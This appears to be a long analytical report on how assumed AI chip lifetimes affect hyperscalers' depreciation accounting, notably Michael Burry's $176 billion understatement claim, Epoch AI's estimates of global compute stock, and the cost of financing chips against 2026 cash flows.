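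The cut comes from lease accounting. A company treats a lease as a purchase, and includes it in capex, if the lease covers most of the building's life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so after the change Microsoft can treat the same lease as ordinary rent. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said the change would bring only "a minimal benefit" to operating income in the year to June 2027, according to CFO Dive. But forecasters who estimate chip purchases from capex could mistake the accounting change for an 8% cut in Microsoft's plans.

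### How Burry reaches $176 billion

In November 2025 Michael Burry, famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, argued on X that it made no sense for the largest technology companies to lengthen the useful lives of equipment in their accounts while buying Nvidia chips and servers with a product cycle of two to three years. He called understating depreciation in this way "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimated that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. According to Fortune (2025), he thought this would inflate reported profits by 26.9% at Oracle and 20.8% at Meta. Parker dates both percentages to 2028.

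Parker declines to endorse these sums without a model that links each year's purchases to each company's schedule. Even a very simple model shows which assumptions would produce them. Suppose the five companies together buy $230 billion of servers in 2026, and their purchases grow 25% a year both before and after. They buy at the start of each year and expect no residual value. The table, in billions of dollars, compares a six-year accounting life with the three-year life at the top of Burry's range.

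| Year | Purchases | Depreciation over six years | Depreciation over three years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 230 | 141 | 187 | 46 |
| 2027 | 288 | 177 | 234 | 57 |
| 2028 | 359 | 221 | 292 | 71 |
| Total | 877 | 539 | 713 | 174 |

The total is almost exactly Burry's. The difference in each year follows a simple formula:

understated depreciation = (purchases in the latest three years − purchases in the three years before) ÷ 6

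A three-year schedule charges a third of a server's cost in each of its first three years and nothing after that. A six-year schedule charges a sixth in each of six years. So the six-year schedule charges a sixth of the cost too little in each of the first three years and a sixth too much in each of the next three. If purchases stay constant from year to year, these errors cancel and total depreciation isn't understated, however wrong the accounting life is. Burry's total therefore depends on both purchase growth and chip lifetimes. The next table varies both, keeping 2026 purchases at $230 billion.

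| True life | Yearly growth in purchases | Understated depreciation, 2026–2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 25% | $250 billion |
| 3 years | 25% | $174 billion |
| 4 years | 25% | $108 billion |
| 5 years | 25% | $50 billion |
| 3 years | 50% | $270 billion |
| 3 years | 10% | $86 billion |
| 3 years | None | $0 |

The model's assumptions about spending are modest. Meta's servers and network assets, measured at cost, grew by 43% in 2025. Servers and network equipment make up about 60% of Alphabet's technical infrastructure, according to edgar.tools (2026), a site that republishes company filings. If Microsoft's share were the same, its original plan for 2026 would include about $114 billion of such equipment, half of what the model assumes for all five companies. If the equipment's true life were three years, Burry's total would probably be too low.

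The weak point of Burry's total is its assumption that servers last three years, because companies that scrapped servers that early could not hide the cost for long. Under a six-year schedule, half of a server's cost is still on the books after three years, and the owner would have to write off that half when it scrapped the server. In the model, these write-offs reduce the understatement for 2026 to 2028 from $174 billion to $76 billion. Burry's full total requires companies to keep three-year-old servers on the books, which mostly means keeping them in use.

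The model also implies charges of about $59 billion for 2025 alone, when servers bought in 2023 would have reached the end of a three-year life. The companies disclosed much smaller amounts. Amazon's shorter assumed server life added $1.4 billion to its 2025 depreciation, and Meta's longer one reduced its depreciation by $2.9 billion. The comparison is rough, because many of the servers bought in 2023 contained no AI chips and the shortage of computing power gave owners good reason to keep old servers running. Still, it is fairly strong evidence that the companies were not scrapping their servers after three years.

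Burry could still be right in a weaker sense. A server can stay in use but earn too little to justify its book value, and the accounts may not reveal this because companies test for write-downs in large groups of assets. Growth also hides this, since companies add new servers with high earnings every year. At Amazon's cloud business, depreciation rose from 11% of sales in the first quarter of 2024 to 19% two years later, according to figures from Hudson Labs. The operating margin was about 38% in both quarters, so other savings and higher prices had covered the extra cost.

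### The replies to Burry

Nvidia answered Burry in a memo that reached the press in November 2025. According to The National Law Review's summary, the company argued that its customers consistently depreciate chips over four to six years, based on their experience of how long chips last and how heavily they use them. Those schedules can't settle the matter because they are what Burry disputes, and Nvidia has an interest in persuading buyers that its chips keep their value. The customers' experience is better evidence, and it fits the low replacement rates in public failure records and the renewals of contracts on older H100s.

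Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued at the DealBook Summit in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Microsoft gave a similar reason when it moved to six-year depreciation in 2022. Better software usually helps new chips too, so an old chip may do more work each year and still fall behind newer ones. Nadella's point makes a longer working life more plausible, but it doesn't establish how much a chip will earn in its final years.

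Cooper's reply, published in September 2026, addresses the accounting itself. He cites differences in companies' plans and expected residual values, and says managers also have a reason to be realistic. If they choose too long a life, they will later have to raise the yearly charge or report a loss on equipment they retire early, and explain either to investors. He gives Amazon's $920 million as an example. Cooper concedes that companies often leave such losses out of the adjusted profits they present to investors, which weakens the incentive. In a growing fleet, the correction also comes late and relates to the smaller purchases of earlier years. In the model above, it offsets a little more than half the shortfall.

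The claim of "fraud" is the weakest part of Burry's case. According to The National Law Review, US rules treat a new accounting life as a change of estimate, and allow it when new information supports it and auditors can check it. Fraud would require managers to knowingly choose wrong lives, and Burry's evidence concerns the speed of Nvidia's product cycle, not what managers believed.

Cooper thinks critics should look instead at how companies depreciate the parts of an asset. International rules require component depreciation, in which a company depreciates each significant part of an asset over that part's own life. An airline, for example, may depreciate an aircraft's frame and its engines over different periods. US rules allow this but don't require it.

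Suppose a company spends $400,000 on a group of servers: $300,000 on chips that it will use for four years, and $100,000 on racks, cabling and cooling that will last eight years and can serve the next set of chips. If it depreciates the two parts separately, the yearly charge is $87,500 for the first four years and $12,500 for the next four. If it depreciates everything over six years, the charge is about $66,700 a year, which is about $21,000, or 24%, too low while the first chips are in use, even though six years is a fair average of the parts' lifetimes. This is why Cooper can find the companies' estimates reasonable and also agree with their critics that depreciation in the early years may be too low.

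Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, reaches a similar conclusion from a chip's earnings. He accepts that GPUs last longer than either side assumes, but argues that they earn most of their money early. In the earlier example, a $40,000 chip earns $20,000 in its first year, its income falls by 30% a year, and it costs $3,000 a year to run. After running costs, it earns about $40,800 over six years, with 42% of that in the first year and 85% in the first three. Straight-line depreciation charges only 17% of the chip's cost in the first year and half in the first three. A schedule that followed the earnings would charge about $16,700 in the first year instead of $6,700.

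How much this matters depends on how steeply rents fall, and the partial recovery in H100 rents after October 2025 shows that income from real chips is less predictable than in the example. Resale prices suggest a moderate error, though the resale market is thin. The National Law Review cites press reports that three-year-old H100 systems sold for less than half the price of new ones, while a six-year schedule would still value them at half their purchase price.

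Analysts at theCUBE Research take a position between the two camps. They expect companies to find other uses for old chips but think that Nvidia's faster releases will shorten accounting lives from six years to about five. In the growing-fleet model, a five-year life would mean $50 billion of understated depreciation over three years, less than a third of Burry's total.

### Three questions that people confuse

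Shivaram Rajgopal, who teaches accounting at Columbia Business School, argued in November 2026 that the two sides are often answering different questions. He separates whether a company spreads the cost of its chips over too many years, whether it spends enough to keep up with competitors, and whether the investment earns more than the cost of financing it. Answering one of these questions may not help answer the others.

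Suppose a $40,000 chip earns $8,500 a year, after running costs, for six years and then stops working. A six-year accounting life is correct, and the company reports a profit of about $1,800 every year. But the investment returns only about 7% a year, so a company that pays 10% for its money would have been better off not buying the chip. Changing the accounting life would not change that return.

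Burry's $176 billion estimate is about companies spreading the cost of their chips over too many years, but he supports it with Nvidia's product cycle, which is mainly evidence of how much they must spend to keep up. A company may buy every new generation because its rivals do, while its old chips go on earning money in other work. As Rajgopal puts it, replacing chips quickly does not prove that the old ones have lost their value. The required spending still matters to investors. Rajgopal cites Warren Buffett's "owner earnings", which adds depreciation back to reported profit and then subtracts the spending a business needs to hold its position. Investors often use depreciation as a rough guide to that spending, but this works only when technology and prices are stable.

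Another critic, Brightman, confuses the cost question with the question of returns. Fortune (2026) reports his argument that hardware becomes obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its running costs, yearly depreciation and the cost of capital. By this test, he finds that the real life of AI hardware is much shorter than five or six years. But the purchase price doesn't affect whether a chip is worth keeping, so a chip that fails this test may have been a poor investment and still be worth running for years. Nvidia and Nadella make the opposite mistake when they treat chips that still work as proof that the accounts are right.

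Rajgopal also lists several values for the same chip: what the company paid, what the chip will earn the company, what a buyer would pay, and what the same computing power would cost new. The last is a useful check on the depreciation schedules because researchers have measured how fast it falls. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the computing power that a dollar buys has grown about fourfold over four years, so the cost of replacing a chip's computing power halves about every two years. The table applies this rate to a $40,000 chip.

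| Years since purchase | Cost of the same computing power, new | Book value, six-year life | Book value, five-year life | Book value, three-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $28,300 | $33,300 | $32,000 | $26,700 |
| 2 | $20,000 | $26,700 | $24,000 | $13,300 |
| 3 | $14,100 | $20,000 | $16,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $10,000 | $13,300 | $8,000 | $0 |
| 5 | $7,100 | $6,700 | $0 | $0 |

By this measure, six-year schedules overstate chips' value for almost five years, by up to $6,700, while a three-year schedule already understates it at the end of the first year. A five-year schedule comes closest at the end of the second, third and fourth years. But the measure counts only speed on 16-bit numbers and uses launch prices. Chips lose value more slowly than it implies in work limited by memory speed, and faster at sites that are short of power. In a shortage like that of spring 2026, buyers may not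 be able to get the new chips near the launch price.

### What outsiders can learn about Meta's chips

Rajgopal tested how much an outsider can check by reconstructing Meta's fleet of AI chips from public data, and he published his assumptions in a spreadsheet. He chose Meta because it does not rent out computing power, which makes its accounts easier to read, and because it has published more than its rivals about how many chips it owns. He concludes that even if chips still work, that doesn't prove the accounting is right or that the investment pays off. In a shorter version for Forbes, he called on Meta to publish a table of its fleet that investors can audit.

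Meta's simplicity also limits the exercise. Meta sells no computing power, so it has no rental income from which to estimate what its older chips are worth, and Rajgopal uses market prices only as a cross-check for a company that never sells its chips. Only managers know how much an old chip contributes to a task such as ranking advertisements, and even they must separate that from the contributions of software, data and engineers. The results for Meta may not apply to Amazon or CoreWeave, whose customers can leave for newer hardware.

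Meta's published accounts don't give enough detail to calculate how much a shorter chip life would raise its depreciation. edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure* lists $98.0 billion of servers and network assets at cost at the end of 2025, but does not separate AI servers from ordinary ones. If Meta had bought all of this equipment in the past three years, a three-year life would raise the yearly charge from about $17.8 billion to $32.7 billion. Equipment older than three years would no longer carry any charge, so the real increase would be smaller, by an amount that depends on ages Meta does not publish. Outsiders cannot estimate the average age from past depreciation, because Meta gives a single total of $57.3 billion for servers, buildings and everything else. Meta also had not yet begun depreciating $50.5 billion of unfinished projects, nearly twice as much as a year earlier.

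### What evidence would settle the dispute

Parker suggests that investors ask companies what life they use for each type of equipment, when they last studied it, and whether the study considered resale prices and other companies' equipment retirements. Companies should also explain how a long life fits with their plans to buy huge numbers of newer chips. A company that uses a long life while making such purchases is assuming that older chips will move to less demanding work, and Parker wants it to disclose and test that assumption.

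The most useful evidence would be a yearly table of a company's AI chips by year of purchase, showing what it paid, how many are still running, how many it has retired and why, and what it received for any it sold. Chips bought in 2023 will reach the end of Burry's three-year life in 2026 and the end of a six-year depreciation schedule in 2029. If companies have retired most of them by the end of 2027, the six-year schedule was much too long, but if most are still running in 2029, three years was too short for that generation.

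Retirements would not show whether the early charges were too low, because a chip may run for six years but earn most of its money in the first two. To test Zeoli's argument, investors would need to know the income from chips bought in each year, or at least how many hours customers rented them and the average price. Cloud companies could supply this more easily than Meta, though they may regard it as a commercial secret. Even full records for chips bought in 2023 would be an imperfect guide to those bought in 2026, because owners kept old chips during a shortage that may not last.

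The companies already have much of this evidence. American auditing standards require auditors to test the data and assumptions behind estimates such as a server's useful life, so managers must be able to support the figure they chose. The same records would help forecasters of computing power, since Epoch AI's totals of AI chips do not subtract retired chips.

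## How much do chip lifetimes change estimates of the world's computing power?

Epoch AI can leave retired chips in its totals with little error because sales have grown so fast. At the recent pace of about 2.5-fold growth a year, the world's compute stock is only about 6% larger if chips last six years than if they last three. The gap widens as growth slows. If sales stop growing, the stock eventually becomes twice as large with six-year lifetimes as with three-year ones.

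### Adding up past purchases

Nobody counts the world's running chips directly. Researchers add up past purchases and estimate how much of the computing power bought in each year is still in use:

compute stock = sum over all past years of (additions in that year × share still in service)

The share starts at 100% and falls as chips break or owners switch them off. Chip lifetimes affect the estimate only through this share.

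When growth is steady, the effect of lifetimes follows a simple formula. Suppose additions grow by a factor g each year and every chip retires at age L. The total computing power ever sold then also grows by g each year, so L years ago it was g^L times smaller than it is now. Everything sold by that date has reached age L and retired. Therefore:

share of all computing power ever sold that has retired = 1 ÷ g^L = g^−L

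At g = 2.5, the retired share is 1 ÷ 15.6, or about 6%, with a three-year chip life and 1 ÷ 244, or 0.4%, with a six-year life. The table shows the share at other growth rates.

| Yearly growth in additions (g) | Two-year life | Three-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 9% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 2.5 times | 16% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 2 times | 25% | 13% | 2% |
| 1.5 times | 44% | 30% | 9% |
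| 1.3 times | 59% | 46% | 21% |

By the same formula, doubling every chip's life from L to 2L raises the stock by a fraction g^−L. Extending lives from three years to six therefore adds 6% at the current growth rate, and would add 30% if additions grew by 50% a year.

Chips retire at different ages, and for a given average life, this variation raises the share of computing power that has retired. If half of all chips last two years and half last four, the average is three years, but at g = 2.5 about 9% of computing power has retired, compared with 6% if every chip lasts three years. The share rises because the chips that retire early were bought more recently, when companies were buying far more.

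### Epoch AI's test with three, five and nine years

In early 2025, Epoch AI estimated the computing power of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and tested how much the assumed lifetime mattered. It listed known AI clusters, with their start dates and GPUs, and estimated what the GPUs had cost. These clusters accounted for about 20% of Nvidia's data-centre sales, so Epoch AI scaled them up to match Nvidia's revenue, assuming the missing clusters used the same mix of GPUs. It multiplied the number of GPUs by their rated speed on 16-bit numbers, then subtracted the computing power of GPUs that had probably failed.

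For that last step, Epoch AI assumed that chips last five years on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. Five is roughly the geometric mean of two estimates, about three and about nine years. The lower estimate came from Titan, the Oak Ridge supercomputer, where Epoch AI took the average time between failures to be 2.9 years per GPU. The higher one came from Meta's Llama 3 training run. Epoch AI noted that many of these failures did not destroy the chip, so both estimates are lower bounds. Later analyses of Titan found that most of its GPUs had no serious fault, which supports this.

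| Average life assumed | Yearly growth in the stock | Stock in early 2025, operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.3 times | 3e21 |
| 5 years | 2.3 times | 4e21 |
| 9 years | 2.3 times | 4e21 |

Here 4e21 means 4 followed by 21 zeros, or about 4 million H100-equivalents. Growth is the same in every row because, when sales grow steadily, the retired share of all chips ever sold stays constant. The stock therefore grows at the same rate as cumulative sales.

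Rounding exaggerates the difference between the totals. At growth of 2.3 times a year and with Epoch AI's assumed spread of lifetimes, the retired share is about 16% for an average life of three years, 3% for five and 0.1% for nine. Epoch AI's unrounded estimate for five years was 3.9e21. Adjusting it by these shares gives about 3.4e21 for three years and 4.0e21 for nine, which round to the figures in the table. Tripling the average life therefore raised the estimate by less than a fifth.

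Other assumptions mattered as much or more. When Epoch AI varied the yearly fall in GPU prices between 10% and 40%, the total ranged from 3e21 to 5e21. Varying the delay between a GPU's sale and its first use from one month to six gave the same range. The lifetime test modelled only hardware failures, but an owner may also replace a working chip to free its power for a better one. The arithmetic is the same whatever the reason for retirement, so the three-year case also shows roughly how early replacement would change the total.

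Retirement has contributed little to the decline in old chips' share of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's Volta generation, which includes the V100, made up 96% of Nvidia's installed computing power at the start of 2020 and only 2% at the end of 2024. Retirements had removed about a quarter of Volta's peak computing power by then. If every Volta chip had stayed in service, its share would still have been less than 3%, because the newer chips were so much faster and more numerous.

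### How Epoch AI counts chips in late 2026

Epoch AI's current database covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer. For Nvidia, Epoch AI divides the company's reported quarterly revenue from AI computing products among chip models, using Nvidia's comments to investors, and then divides each model's share by an estimated average price. For example, it estimates that Nvidia sold about 541,000 B300s in the third quarter of 2025 at about $43,000 each. Each B300 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, so these sales added about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI uses a similar method for Google's chips, based on the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. For Amazon's chips, it relies mainly on Amazon's own statements.

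The database counts Nvidia's chips only from 2022 onward. This excludes older chips that still work, which partly offsets the failure to subtract retired ones. Epoch AI justifies the starting date by estimating that a typical chip lasts three to six years and by pointing to the growth in sales since 2022. It also notes that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted forever. At g = 2.5, they would make up 84%.

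Chip lifetimes matter somewhat more now that growth has slowed. In early 2026, Epoch AI estimated that computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In October it reported that quarterly additions had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of further slowing were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. If chips last three years, the formula gives a retired share of 6% at 2.5-fold growth, up from 3% at 3.3-fold growth.

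Historical sales figures allow a more direct check than the formula. Companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If every chip were retired after exactly three years, those installed before 2023 would have been out of use by then. In a 2025 study, Epoch AI estimated Nvidia's total at the start of 2023 at about 0.85 million H100-equivalents, or about 4% of the 20 million. This share is below the 6% in the table because sales grew unusually fast in 2023.

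A year later, the chips sold in 2023, about 1.3 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, would also retire under the three-year rule. If 2026 sales were 2.5 times 2025 sales, the total ever sold would reach roughly 45 to 53 million by the end of that year, and about 2.1 million of those, or 4% to 5%, would have retired. Forecasters who disagree about whether chips last three years or six should therefore give almost the same figure for the compute stock today.

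### Installation delays and other errors

How quickly owners install new chips affects the estimate much more than chip lifetimes do. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 fall to about 16 million in operation (20% fewer) if installation takes one quarter, and to about 12 million (40% fewer) if it takes two.

A version of the same formula shows why a delay of a few months matters so much. If every chip waits d years before it starts work, the share of computing power sold but not yet running is 1 − g^−d, which at g = 2.5 is 20% for one quarter and 37% for two. Delay can reduce the stock more than retirement does because the newest chips are faster and more numerous than the oldest. Retirement would reduce the stock as much as a one-quarter delay only if every chip retired after about a year and nine months.

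There is little direct evidence on these delays. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months from receiving hardware to earning money from it, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. But a chip may also spend time with the server assembler after Nvidia records the sale. Technical problems can delay a whole generation of chips. Many owners of Nvidia's GB200 systems waited months in early 2025 because the racks had heating problems. Epoch AI's model of frontier developers' computing power allows for delays of half a quarter to two quarters. Epoch AI estimates that about 74% of the computing power Meta owned at the end of 2025 was running (range 62% to 91%).

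Applying one typical delay to every chip can also mislead. Epoch AI gives the example of an industry in which two-thirds of chips wait a year in storage and owners install the rest almost at once. At g = 2.5, 60% of all computing power sold would be running, but a forecaster who applied a one-year delay to every chip would get 40%. Very long delays should eventually reduce sales, since buyers have little reason to keep ordering chips they can't install, so strong sales are some evidence that owners installed their earlier purchases.

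The number of chips sold is also uncertain. Most of Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips could be about 1.5 times too high or too low. For example, Jensen Huang's figures imply that Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025, while Epoch AI's model gives 2.54 million. The difference is worth about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chip from 2.5 million units to 1.4 million after Amazon published a figure. The table compares these errors with the effect of chip lifetimes.

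| Source of error | Effect on the total of 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Two-quarter installation delay | 8 million fewer |
| One-quarter installation delay | 4 million fewer |
| Chips from designers that Epoch AI doesn't cover | Up to about 2 million more |
| Nvidia's higher figure for Blackwell GPUs | 1.2 million more |
| Three-year life for every chip | About 0.9 million fewer |
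| Correction to Trainium2, already made | 0.7 million fewer |

Better data on retirements would therefore do less to improve today's estimates than better data on when new chips start work.

### The choice of unit

The unit of measurement changes how much old chips count. H100-equivalents compare chips by their rated speed on 8-bit numbers, but memory and the connections between chips often limit how fast a model answers users. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index that accounts for both. According to Epoch AI's research page *AI chips*, capacity for agentic inference (running AI agents) grew 4.6-fold in a year on this index, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing power.

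If both rates continued, retiring chips after three years would have removed 1% of all the agentic inference capacity ever sold and 6% of the 8-bit computing power. Old chips would matter even less for running agents than their rated speed suggests. This fits the SemiAnalysis finding that the largest sparse models run best on the newest systems. The A100 can still be competitive for other work, such as serving a small sparse model, and an index based on that work would give old chips more weight.

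Computing power could also be measured by memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can read their memory. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces an Epoch AI chart in which the total bandwidth shipped with AI chips has grown 4.1-fold a year. The chart covers only high-bandwidth memory, which sits in separate modules beside the processor. Chips made by Groq and Cerebras build their memory into the processor itself, so the chart doesn't count their bandwidth, however high it is.

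Chip lifetimes matter for forecasts of electricity demand, even though forecasts of computing power can ignore them. The rates that Del Sozzo and colleagues found imply that computing power per watt has grown by a factor of about 1.55 a year. If additions of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year, additions measured in megawatts grow only about 1.6-fold. If chips last three years, about 24% of the power capacity of all chips ever sold would have been retired, compared with 6% if they last six.

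Electricity limits also mean that retiring old chips can increase the world's computing power. A megawatt that runs about 700 H100s could instead run about 480 B300s, which are worth about 1,200 H100-equivalents. Replacing the H100s at a site with no spare electricity therefore raises that site's computing power by about 70%. The world total also rises if the B300s would otherwise have sat in a warehouse, and a forecast that only subtracted the retired chips would wrongly show a decline. If the B300s could have run at another site with spare electricity, retiring the H100s lowers the total.

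### When sales stop growing

All of this depends on rapid growth in purchases. Epoch AI says total AI capex will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, but that rapid growth is not guaranteed after that. The table shows the stock if annual additions grow 2.5-fold each year until they reach an amount F, then stay there. The stock is in multiples of F, starting with the first year in which companies buy F. In the last two columns, additions instead halve to F/2 in the second year and stay there.

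| Year | Additions stay at F: three-year life | Additions stay at F: six-year life | Additions halve: three-year life | Additions halve: six-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6F | 1.7F | 1.6F | 1.7F |
| 2 | 2.4F | 2.6F | 1.9F | 2.1F |
| 3 | 3.0F | 3.6F | 2.0F | 2.6F |
| 4 | 3.0F | 4.6F | 1.5F | 3.1F |
| 5 | 3.0F | 5.4F | 1.5F | 3.4F |
| 6 | 3.0F | 6.0F | 1.5F | 3.5F |
| 7 | 3.0F | 6.0F | 1.5F | 3.0F |

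If the same number of chips is bought each year and each lasts three years, the stock stops growing in the third year, when retirements catch up with purchases. With a six-year life, the stock grows until the sixth year and ends up twice as large. In general, with constant purchases, the stock levels off at the number bought each year multiplied by the average life, however much individual lives vary.

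If additions halve, chip lifetime affects both the size of the stock and whether it is growing or shrinking. With a three-year life, the stock peaks at 2F in the third year and then falls by a quarter, because the first year's chips retire and purchases half that size replace them. With a six-year life, the stock keeps growing until the sixth year, when it is more than twice as large as with a three-year life. It then drops to 3F as the first year's chips retire.

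Suppose companies buy 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about 2.5 times as many as in 2025, and the same number every year afterwards. In 2028, two years after growth stopped, the stock would be about 90 million if chips last three years and 109 million if they last six. That difference of about 20% is no larger than the effect of a one-quarter installation delay today. In 2031 the stock would be 90 million or 180 million, so lifetimes matter far more to a forecast that reaches into the 2030s.

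Flat additions would imply a sharp slowdown in spending, because chips keep improving. Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar improves by about 30% a year, so spending would have to fall by about 23% a year to keep additions flat. If spending stayed flat instead, additions would grow by 30% a year and the stock would keep growing. In that case, the stock would eventually be 46% larger with a six-year chip life than with a three-year life.

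Published projections based on spending often leave out chip retirement. Epoch AI expects spending growth of about 70% a year to produce two- to threefold growth in capacity, and in one of its illustrations the installed stock triples every year for five years. If the stock does triple each year, leaving out retirement makes little difference, because even with a three-year chip life only about 4% of the computing power ever sold has been retired. But if spending grew 20% a year, so that additions grew about 1.6-fold, the same method would eventually overstate the stock by about a third with a three-year chip life and about 7% with a six-year life.

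A real slowdown would probably also change the chips' economic life. If sales stalled because factories could not make enough chips or memory, rents would rise and owners would keep old chips for longer, as they did in early 2026. If customers wanted less computing power instead, rents would fall and owners would switch off chips that no longer covered their running costs. The stock in operation could then shrink faster than the table shows, but owners could turn those chips back on when rents recovered, unless the chips had been scrapped or their power and space had been reused.

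## How do lifetime assumptions change how many chips can be paid for?

Chip lifetimes barely affect the count of chips in use today, but they have a much larger effect on how many chips a given income can pay for. An owner who must recover a chip's price in three years needs about 75% more income from it each year than one who has six. Whether this limits purchases depends on who is paying. Hyperscalers long paid for their chips with cash from their businesses, but in the third quarter of 2026 that cash no longer covered the cost.

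### The yearly cost of owning a chip

The buyer of a chip has to earn back its price, plus interest on the money tied up in it. The capital recovery cost is the yearly income, after running costs, that does exactly this over the chip's life:

capital recovery cost = price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−L)

Here r is the yearly interest rate and L is the life in years. Banks use the same formula to set the payments on a fixed-rate mortgage. The table applies the formula to a chip that costs $40,000 installed, assuming 10% interest and that customers rent the chip 80% of the time (about 7,000 hours a year).

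| Life | Capital recovery cost per year | Per rented hour | Chips that $1 billion a year supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $23,000 | $3.29 | 43,000 |
| 3 years | $16,100 | $2.30 | 62,000 |
| 4 years | $12,600 | $1.80 | 79,000 |
| 5 years | $10,600 | $1.51 | 95,000 |
| 6 years | $9,200 | $1.31 | 109,000 |
| 8 years | $7,500 | $1.07 | 133,000 |

At 10% interest, the same annual income can pay for about 1.75 times as many chips if they last six years instead of three. The ratio would be exactly two without interest, but the owner of a longer-lived chip pays interest for longer. At 15% interest, it drops to about 1.66.

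Running costs are the first of two things that make the real difference smaller, because the owner has to pay them however long the chip lasts. At the 61 cents an hour assumed earlier for an H100, they add about 76 cents to each rented hour, which brings the price the owner needs to charge to $3.06 an hour with a three-year life and $2.07 with a six-year one. Customers with a fixed budget could rent about 1.5 times as many chips at the six-year price.

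The other is that rents tend to fall as a chip ages, while the formula assumes the same income every year. Suppose income after running costs falls by 20% a year, roughly as fast as H100 rents fell between 2023 and 2025. The owner then needs to earn $19,500 in the first year if the chip lasts three years and $14,100 if it lasts six, a ratio of about 1.4. The ratio is this low because a chip that lasts six years still earns most of its income in the first three.

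The level of rents can matter more than either. At the H100's late November 2026 rental price of $2.95 an hour, the owner of this $40,000 chip would recover its cost in a little over three years. At the October 2025 price of $1.70, that would take almost ten years, longer than most owners would expect to run it.

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) argues that quick payback usually offsets short chip lives, because a new data centre's revenues and profits typically exceed its cost after only a few quarters, and owners can move older chips to less demanding work. If that is right, it matters little to a buyer whether a chip lasts three years or six. The rents quoted earlier only partly support this. At short-term prices, a megawatt of B300s brings in about $46 million a year and costs about $50 million to build, so it pays for itself in about 13 months before running costs.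 On five-year contracts, which bring in between $9.7 million and $18.7 million a year, payback takes roughly three to five years, so an owner who has signed one needs the chips to last.

### Economic life and accounting life

The lifetime in the formula has to be the chip's economic life, the number of years it earns money. If a chip earns money for six years, its owner needs $9,200 a year from it, whether they depreciate it over three years or six.

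Overestimating a chip's economic life can lose the owner money. An owner who sets prices for a six-year life collects $9,200 a year. If the chip stops being worth running after three years, those payments are worth only about $22,800 at the time of purchase, and the owner never recovers the other $17,200 of the investment.

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a paper on whether AI investment is a financial bubble, applies a similar test to whole companies. AI revenue must at least equal capex divided by the useful life, plus running costs, plus the cost of capital multiplied by the capital invested. For a single chip, this agrees with the capital recovery cost. Depreciation and interest on the remaining book value fall from $10,700 in the first year to $7,300 in the sixth, and these six payments have the same present value at purchase as six payments of $9,200. For a company that has been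 buying chips for years, the test as written is too lenient, because it divides only the current year's capex by the useful life and leaves out the cost of chips bought earlier.

### Spending and cash flow in 2026

A few companies pay for most of the AI build-out. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts their planned spending at up to $828 billion, excluding Oracle: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX. Some of this money is for buildings, and some is unrelated to AI. The article also reports that several banks, including Evercore and Bank of America, expect AI-related capex to reach $1 trillion in 2027.

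In mid-2026 Epoch AI projected when this spending would exceed the companies' operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before any investment. It fitted growth trends to the quarterly accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow was growing about 23% a year and cash capex about 70%. If those trends continued, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash-flow trend earlier moved that date by at most about a quarter.

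The projection held. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the five companies spent $556.9 billion on capex in the first nine months of 2026 and generated $542.9 billion from operations. Capex had never before exceeded operating cash flow in data going back to 2011. Free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capex, fell from $143.5 billion a year earlier to -$14 billion. The table shows Epoch AI's projection for each company and the company's free cash flow in the third quarter, as reported in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

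| Company | When Epoch AI expected capex to overtake cash flow | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Already had | – |
| Amazon | Mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

Epoch AI forecast the total correctly, but Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, three quarters earlier than forecast, and Meta's turned negative a year earlier than forecast. Single quarters are noisy, though. Alphabet's deficit included a $5.2 billion EU fine and the cost of stockpiling its TPU chips. Microsoft's surplus was larger than planned because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late, which pushed some spending into later quarters.

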